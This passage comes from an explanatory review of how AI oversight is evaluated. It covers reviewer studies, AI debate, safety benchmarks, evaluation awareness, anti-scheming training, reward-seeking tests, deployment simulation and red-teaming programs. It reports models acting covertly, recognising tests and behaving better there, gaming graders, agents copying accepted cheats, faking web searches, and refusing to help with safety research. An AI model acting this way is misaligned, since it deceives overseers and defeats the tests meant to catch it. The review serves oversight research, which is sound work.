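Nearly everyone did some checking in both halves, so a log that recorded only whether people checked would have shown no change. Participants got better at choosing and interpreting their checks. This is consistent with feedback teaching people where an AI fails, but every participant received feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 75 percent of those in the billing task and 8 percent of those in another.

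Participants' confidence hardly changed. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they left a defect in place, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say when they need help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a screen designed to make an agent's work easier to check. The 12 participants found errors faster with the screen (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). In the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

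A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and across the whole study, participants caught hidden defects about equally often before and after a visible failure. The finding is worth testing again because agents now succeed far more often than they fail, so most reviewers will have just seen a success.

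*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies in the wider field use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so they provide little evidence about what oversight involves in someone's daily work. All of the experiments described here share this limit.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Reviewers will need more help as AI systems take on work that people cannot check unaided. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept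 one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read. Letting the judge read the article worked at least as well, and debate brought little or no benefit when nothing was hidden. In those experiments, debate may have worked mainly by giving the judge missing information.

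*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps even when the judge can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and judges checked less when they had a critic. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16 to 31 percent under debate.

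This is close to a ready-made CMO configuration, with evidence on the mechanism as well as the outcome. But the two conditions always occurred together, so we can't tell from five pairings whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or a mediocre critic would help a judge who does. Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, which suggests that a company could skip the rest of the argument.

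People may respond to debate differently than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, designed so that about half of the judges started with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Its final score was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but the percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, too few to rule out chance for a gap of that size. With two answers to choose from, 57.6 percent is also not far above guessing.

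When AI models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Weak judges may do better with a less combative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their differences step by step. This improved on debate by 6.3 percent for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for two stronger ones.

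Debate may matter most in training, where a model can learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. With one, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded answers they knew to be correct, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap:

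(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The method worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In trials without a limit, the critic learned to win by writing long arguments, which the judge favored. The word limit is therefore part of the context, and the result may not hold for subjects where a sound objection takes more than 150 words.

### Four configurations and how to test them

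These results suggest four CMO configurations. Each is still a hypothesis, since researchers found most of the patterns after the fact or in small groups.

| Configuration | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Where people soon learn whether each decision was right (C), explanations teach them which cases the AI gets wrong (M), and they reject more of its errors (O) | Randomly assign explanations, feedback, both or neither, and track decisions over several weeks | Feedback helps just as much without explanations, or all the gain appears in the first few cases |
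| Where the harm lies in earlier steps and reviewers have time to read (C), seeing those steps beside the user's instructions lets them notice the conflict (M), and they approve fewer unsafe requests (O) | Randomly vary both the screen and the length of the queue | The fuller screen helps just as much when reviewers have only a few seconds |
| Where an agent has just done several tasks correctly (C), reviewers take a passed test as proof (M) and miss hidden faults (O) | Randomly place 0, 1, 5 or 20 correct tasks between a visible failure and a planted fault | Reviewers catch as many faults after 20 correct tasks as after none |
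| Where a critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge can test its claims (C), the judge checks the objection (M) and accepts fewer wrong answers (O) | Pair strong and weak critics with judges who must, or need not, test each claim before deciding | Judges who test nothing gain just as much from a strong critic |

In the middle two experiments, violations should be rare, as they are at work, so the experiments must be much larger. The 80 volunteers who tested the four screens made 960 decisions, 480 of them on unsafe requests. If only one request in 100 had been unsafe, they would have seen about ten, or two or three for each screen. Collecting 480 decisions on unsafe requests at that rate would take 48,000 decisions in total. At 33 seconds each, that is about 440 hours of reviewing, or five and a half hours for each of 80 reviewers. A company that already employs reviewers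 could fit this into a working day.

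## Benchmarks, behavioral tests and deployment data

The number of faults those reviewers have to catch depends on the model, which developers mostly judge by testing it before release. On a typical safety benchmark, the model responds to a fixed set of harmful requests. A scorer, usually another AI model with written criteria, decides whether each response is unsafe, and the score is the share of unsafe responses.

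That share is an average, and its weights come from whoever chose the requests. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 2 percent of requests about weapons and 20 percent of requests about fraud. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its unsafe rate is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 percent

If nine in ten harmful requests from real users are about fraud, the rate in use is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 percent

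Anyone applying a score to everyday use has to know the mix of requests users make. They must also assume that the scorer counts the right things as harmful, that the software around the model makes no difference, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers presenting them discussed validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

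### One set of answers, five scores

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five safety benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts and scored every answer with all five scoring methods. The results for prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how much the scoring method matters.

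| Scoring method | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A serious breach of usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever prompts and scorer the researchers combined, but models in the middle moved a good deal. One of these, a model adapted for finance, ranged over nine places out of 13. Buyers are most likely to need a ranking for models in the middle, because the safest and least safe are obvious without one. The benchmarks also ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, where more depends on the situation.

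Software around the model can change the score too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, both directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work. One scaffold splits each question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average but raised it in some cases. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

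Gringras traced part of the effect to how the scaffold split multiple-choice questions. It usually dropped the answer options, so the copies were answering an open question. In a separate experiment, changing the format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, though the two formats also needed different scoring methods, which may account for some of the difference. The average alone doesn't separate the loss caused by altering the test from any loss caused by dividing up the work.

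Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. According to *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect safety scores because their developers' filters blocked the harmful prompts before the models saw them. The filters protect anyone who uses the models through them, but the scores don't measure how either model would respond to a harmful prompt that got through.

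### Describing the setting before the test

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* proposes that organizations describe their own setting before they choose a test. Its example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI system to rank job applicants. Managers, recruiters and others affected by the system would produce a "context brief" covering the workflow, the pressures on staff and the questions they care about, such as whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers. The brief also separates questions that an evaluator can answer from the model's outputs from those that require watching people use the system. The brief is close to a program theory, although the process focuses on what to measure rather than on rival explanations.

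The same group, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University, also wants to observe AI use on a large scale. Schwartz and Waters set out the plan in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (March 2026). They use "user entropy" to mean the variety of ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a system, and they complain that benchmarks treat this variety as noise. In FRAME's testing sandbox, large panels of people would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, while scripted chatbot sessions covered the same tasks. A "metrics hub" would turn the records into indicators, such as how much time people spent correcting the AI's work.

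The white paper is a proposal and reports no results. Comparing panels with scripts is a good idea because the difference shows what people add. But a panelist working remotely on an invented task has no monthly target or queue of 300 claims, so the sandbox could easily miss the pressures that led caseworkers in the second benefits office to approve everything.

### Two explanations for 0.4 percent

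Even a realistic task can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. This problem, called evaluation awareness, complicated Apollo Research's study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The study examined safety training meant to reduce scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions such as lying, sabotaging work and deliberately doing badly on a test.

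The researchers used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to cite and apply a written specification, in this case one that included rules against deceptive or covert actions. They trained two OpenAI models on a narrow set of situations in which secretly breaking a rule would bring an advantage. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that covered a wider range of settings and misbehavior.

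| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3: covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o3: written reasoning mentions being in a test | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini: covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| o4-mini: written reasoning mentions being in a test | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Two CMO configurations predict this fall in covert actions. In one, where deception would help the model (C), the model applies the rules it has learned (M) and acts openly (O). In the other, where the situation looks like a test (C), the model recognizes it and does what the testers want (M), so it also acts openly (O). The two would differ only in real use, where the second kind of model might act covertly again.

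The researchers tested for the second mechanism with counterfactual interventions on o3's reasoning. Reasoning about being in a test caused the model to take fewer covert actions. Recognizing the test could therefore explain some of the improvement, but the study did not establish how much.

The published figures set a limit on the part that spoken awareness can explain. Suppose that after training, o3 would have acted covertly in every one of the 4.5 percent of cases where it mentioned a test, and that awareness alone stopped it. Covert actions would then have fallen only to

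13 − 4.5 = 8.5 percent

They fell to 0.4 percent, so most of the drop must come either from better conduct or from awareness that the model did not write down. Later work makes unwritten awareness hard to dismiss. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behavior on several kinds of test, including a suite from this research on scheming, and asked whether each transcript came from a test. It answered yes at least 98.9 percent of the time for every kind. In the alignment tests, however, its original reasoning had mentioned a test in at most about 27 percent of cases. Recognizing a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, and a model that notices may not act on it, so this shows only that unwritten awareness could be common.

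Spoken awareness of being tested also rose, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent, during a separate OpenAI training run that included no safety training, so anti-scheming training is not the only cause. When researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor before anti-scheming training, the training largely suppressed the goal, but further probing still found cases where the model pursued it. Additional training on other skills raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Apollo Research concluded that anti-scheming training, as studied, would not be enough for future models.

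### What models do when they notice

Most evidence suggests that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it studied became less willing to start a war when told that the question tested their alignment. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models something similar greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. But *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might instead misbehave because it realizes that actions in a simulation have no consequences, and the test would then make it look worse than it is.

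A change in behavior after such a cue does not prove that the model recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. Telling the models a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, and telling them the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Perhaps both introductions simply made the models more cautious.

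The same researchers compared several measures of evaluation awareness and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant. A developer who reports a single awareness rate may therefore omit the kind that matters. A high rate can still stop an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

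### Changing what the model expects

In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to separate two mechanisms that produce identical behavior. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers intend will act the same as a "reward-seeking" model, which tries only to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about the grader.

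The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers made the two preferences conflict because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the developers' preference too. They used documents rather than instructions in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such instructions as a test.

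Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though using it would let the copy finish the job. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Broke the promise | Model believes the grader rewards finishing | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
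| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise less often when it believed that leadership wanted honesty, the opposite of what we would expect if it had been following its developers' wishes. In a test based only on the second column, the model would have appeared fairly honest.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the developer or the user. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, although it did less well with the model trained to please users. The increase in reward-seeking during o3's training was clearer on some coding tasks than on others, and the invented documents may have differed in ways the researchers overlooked.

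These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not explain why anti-scheming training worked. But researchers could use the same method to investigate this, by teaching one copy of the anti-scheming model that graders punish covert actions and another that graders reward them. If both copies still acted openly, better conduct would be the more likely explanation.

### Making a test harder to recognize

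The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to make its tests look more like ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked some of these and judged all the ones they checked to be false alarms.

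Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. The researchers varied each part of the scenario separately, so they could look for the reason, which a single refusal rate would not have shown. The models refused mostly because of the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Overall, they refused about as often when the research did not threaten to change them.

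Souly and colleagues also distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment, the best model could tell the results from real work only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sabotage tasks were much easier to spot because models noticed that the situations were unusually sensitive. When it reasoned first, the Opus preview said it might be in a test in 17.1 percent of cases, compared with 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

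The researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task may do little harm to a test, since the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use. This is reasonable if the model cannot tell a real high-stakes task from an invented one. A model that could tell them apart might behave well only in the invented one. Souly and colleagues accept that they might miss a model that waits to misbehave until it is confident nobody will catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

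### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in July 2026, starts from real conversations with an earlier model instead of invented tasks. The researchers keep each conversation up to a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts several kinds of misbehavior, and OpenAI can use the rates as a forecast to check after release. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

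The simulation was good at predicting which problems would become more or less common. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92 percent of the time on disallowed content, compared with 54 percent for prompts OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before. Across all categories, including deception and other misaligned actions, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can reveal serious faults, but they give a poor picture of ordinary use.

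The simulation did less well at predicting the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It would therefore be most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one.

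The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Most of the error remained, so a change in what users asked could not be the main reason. The simulated environment differed from the real one, and the conversations alone did not capture enough of that context. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

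Replaying conversations did make the test hard to recognize. Asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 classed about 5 percent of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated ones was within 2.6 times that. But rare disasters remain out of reach. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 0.10

OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare and severe risks. Outsiders also lack the private conversations that make the method work best. When the researchers used an older public collection of chats, their predictions of which of two models would do better were right 64 percent of the time. Because the simulation stops at the model's reply, it can't show whether the user believed a false answer or acted on it.

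### Agents that see one another's cheating

A model may also behave differently when it works with other models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could open a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent of those that saw a cheat labeled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

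Vaid considers two explanations. Agents might take the label as permission, or they might simply learn a working method from the record. Further experiments changed one factor at a time.

| What the agents saw | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat, only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 | 4 of 68 without the sentence |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the line |
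| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 59 of 172 | — |
| A cheat with no author or label, shown to an agent working alone | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 without it |

The first two results favor the permission explanation, because the sentence supplied no method and the audit line left the method in view. (The sentence might also have worked as an incentive, by telling agents what would get their code accepted.) The last two results suggest that seeing a method also matters. If the label is the cause, a company should accept work only after stricter, hidden tests. If seeing the method is the cause, the company should also remove rejected cheats from the shared record, a step Vaid recommends testing.

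The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

Whether agents cheated depended on both the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheating neighbor is not enough on its own to make an agent cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems.

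The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents seem to have learned exploits from a shared message board. It notes that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid could largely rule out this kind of explanation because copies of the same model saw different records.

### Does a model have mechanisms?

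Realist evaluators may object to using "permission" here, because the term comes from the study of people. For Pawson and Tilley, mechanisms are the social or psychological drivers behind people's decisions, and it is unclear whether a model has such drivers. Safety training also changes the model directly, much as fluoride acts on teeth, rather than making an offer that can be accepted or refused.

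Evidence about a model's reasoning is also hard to trust. In a realist interview, a model's answers may simply agree with the evaluator's theory, and its written reasoning can leave out what determined its answers. Describing a pattern in the outputs with a word for human thinking may then seem to explain the pattern when it only names it.

Some definitions of mechanism, however, are broad enough to include AI models, and the original analogy for a mechanism was gunpowder, which does not reason. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo start from a definition that covers unobservable physical, social or psychological processes. *Keeping it real* (2020), a paper on a realist evaluation of a program to help officials use research, defines mechanisms as forces, powers, processes or interactions that produce change, with people's reasoning as one part.

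Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible with caseworkers. They can give opposite beliefs to two copies of the same model, or show identical agents the same cheat under different labels. The results can be stronger evidence of how a model responds than an interview is of how a person responds.

The extension is therefore reasonable for a model's responses to instructions, shared records and expected rewards, as long as the evaluator defines each mechanism by what changes the response. In Vaid's experiments, "permission" should mean only that agents cheat more when the record shows that a cheat was accepted, without implying that they feel entitled to cheat. For safety training, the mechanism would be whatever the model has learned to respond to, such as a rule or signs that it is being tested, rather than the adjustment of its weights.

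Measurements inside a model can provide evidence of such a mechanism, but so far that evidence is weak. Vaid trained a probe on the internal activity of a small open model to distinguish working alone (0) from being told that cheating was allowed (1). Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

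Mechanisms in models may also be less durable than those in people. A configuration based on gpt-5.6-luna's response to an "accepted" label already fails for Claude Opus 5.5, so an evaluator would have to retest it with each new model.

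## Red teaming programs

Red teams look for mistakes nobody has listed yet, while benchmarks and replayed conversations count the ones developers already know how to recognize. A red team can be a developer's own staff, outside experts, volunteers at a public event or software, and some laws now call for red teaming. Besides the attacks, a red teaming program needs people to decide what to test and when, judge the results, pass them to those who can fix the faults, and check the repairs.

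A red-team attack does not itself change the system, so any gain in safety comes from what people do before or after it. Those actions can improve safety in at least five ways.

| Mechanism | Context it needs | What an evaluator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find failures that nobody expected | Access to the whole system, enough time, and testers with varied expertise | Faults of kinds that earlier tests did not cover |
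| Developers get a reason to fix a fault, and examples to work with | Time before release, and engineers free to do the repairs | Repairs that hold when somebody tries new attacks |
| Managers learn enough to delay or limit a release | Testers who can safely report bad news, and someone with authority to act on it | Releases that managers postponed or restricted because of a finding |
| Engineers take more care because they know a test is coming | A test they cannot predict in detail, and a cost to them if the product fails | Fewer faults at the first test of each new product |
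| Outsiders come to trust the system | Testers whom outsiders consider independent, and published results | Wider use of the system, whether or not it is safer |

None of the studies below was a realist evaluation, so these mechanisms are hypotheses to read them with.

The last mechanism can do harm. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that companies building on a developer's model may skip their own tests because they trust that the model is safe enough. This trust is dangerous if the red team missed serious faults or the developer never fixed them. Trust was dangerous in a similar way in the invented company, where owners relied on the reviewer to catch mistakes.

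### What a count of failures leaves out

Reports on red teaming often give the number of successful attacks. Gray Swan (2025), which runs red teaming contests, reports that a month-long contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute produced 62,000 successful attacks against 22 models. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, so about 3.4 percent succeeded. Half as many attempts at the same success rate would have produced 31,000 successes, even though the models would have been equally weak.

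Roughly,

failures found = attempts × share of attempts that succeed

The count therefore rises when testers work harder or when the system is weaker. It also leaves out what happened next, as two hypothetical programs show.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 10% |
| Failures found | 200 | 100 |
| Separate faults behind them | 4 | 10 |
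| Faults that stay fixed when new testers try again | 0 | 8 |

Program A found twice as many failures in a system that was much harder to break, but it made nobody safer. A manager who paid testers for each failure they found would encourage more testing of this kind. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that some testers with little time kept producing whichever kind of failure was easiest.

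An attack success rate is more informative than a count of successful attacks, but it depends on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people who enter open contests range from experts to beginners. The best contestants may therefore succeed easily even when the average rate is low. If the rate falls after repairs, the repairs may have worked, but the testers may also have run out of ideas, or the model may have learned to recognize a test.

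If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults (6 of 12), so perhaps it found half of all the faults there are:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of an estimated 20 faults, which leaves about four. The method assumes, probably wrongly, that every fault is equally easy to find and that the teams do not think alike. Both teams will tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, so the true number left is probably higher. Two teams with the same training would find many of the same faults and could wrongly conclude that almost none remained.

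### Who should attack and who should judge

Google DeepMind ran an early test of how to staff and instruct a red team. In January 2024, for *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models and tried to make it break a safety rule. Software generated each person's instructions by randomly combining settings, such as the rule to target and the kind of everyday use to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both.

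The instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly across most of these groups. It is less clear whether the instructions work better than letting testers do as they like, because the researchers compared the resulting conversations only with those from two earlier exercises, which had different aims. They acknowledge that this comparison could not replace an experiment.

They also looked at conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30 percent of these fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, and 13 percent into one about software and images, compared with 1 percent and zero in their own exercise. This shows that a red team can cover its chosen area evenly and still miss much of what bothers users, though the difference is not a failure on their part, because they had chosen to study other harms.

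Matching people to groups was closer to a controlled comparison, because some of the people judging a conversation belonged to the group it concerned and others did not.

| Share judged to break the rule | Members of the group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. (For the two rules combined, the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 39 percent in one place and 30 percent in another, and neither is consistent with the figures for the separate rules.) Most conversations had judges of only one kind, so differences between the conversations might explain part of the gap.

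The researchers' reading of the judges' comments suggests that members of a group and outsiders noticed different things, and that members were not simply stricter. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass without comment. A program that used only one kind of judge would therefore miss some failures, however strict its instructions were.

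Members of each group made half of the attacks on it, and their attacks were not significantly more successful than other people's. A program with a limited budget should therefore focus on recruiting judges before attackers, at least for hate speech in English, the only language tested.

Newer research compares human red teamers with software. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges it studied. Software did best on problems that called for systematic search, though people sometimes did better when a new idea was needed. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an automated system on one open model with different libraries of attacks. The system succeeded 75 percent of the time with attacks devised by people, 78 percent with attacks devised by the software, and 82 percent with both, although the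 paper's text gives the last figure as 86. The two libraries evidently complement each other a little. But the software was using attacks that people had already devised, and a team of people working alongside software might do better or worse.

These comparisons measure success against known targets, but the main reason to hire a red team is to find unknown ones. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), another automated system, covered all nine of its risk categories within its first 500 successes. Its designers had written those categories, so the result can't show whether the system would find a risk outside them.

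### Three large programs

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what its members learned. The team advises starting from the harm a product could do where people will use it, because the same model is far more dangerous when summarizing patients' records than when helping someone write stories. They use software to try many attacks quickly, but rely on experts to judge the results in medicine and other specialist subjects, where AI graders are less reliable. They also test how chatbots respond to people in distress, even though no attacker is involved.

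The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining red teaming with other tests. Przybocki, a NIST official, is quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* as saying that human testers can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. These tasks were harmless stand-ins in which a spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information. Kennedy and colleagues, who helped to run the red teaming, report that 457 people enrolled.

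NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications as examples. They run from 0 to 10, and higher ones mean more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because their tasks differed, but within each row, the result depends heavily on the test. The travel planner did nearly perfectly on fixed prompts but worse when people used it, while the meal planner did much worse on fixed prompts than with people. There were only five fixed prompts for travel, three for television and eight for meals, so a few bad answers could change a score a lot. The television guide did worse with ordinary users than with attackers. Trained annotators rated the two sets of conversations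 about equally, so the gap came from the users' own low opinion of the guide.

Even deciding what counts as a failure was difficult. In one set of judgments on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and "can't tell" 111 times. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how much effort a success took, which a count of failures alone leaves out. NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

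Singapore's program drew on expertise that few developers have in-house. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, a summary by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, reports that 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in late 2024. They first listed the stereotypes that mattered most in their own countries, such as those about caste in India, and then tested four models for them while posing as ordinary users. In half a day they recorded 1,335 successful attempts to elicit these stereotypes.

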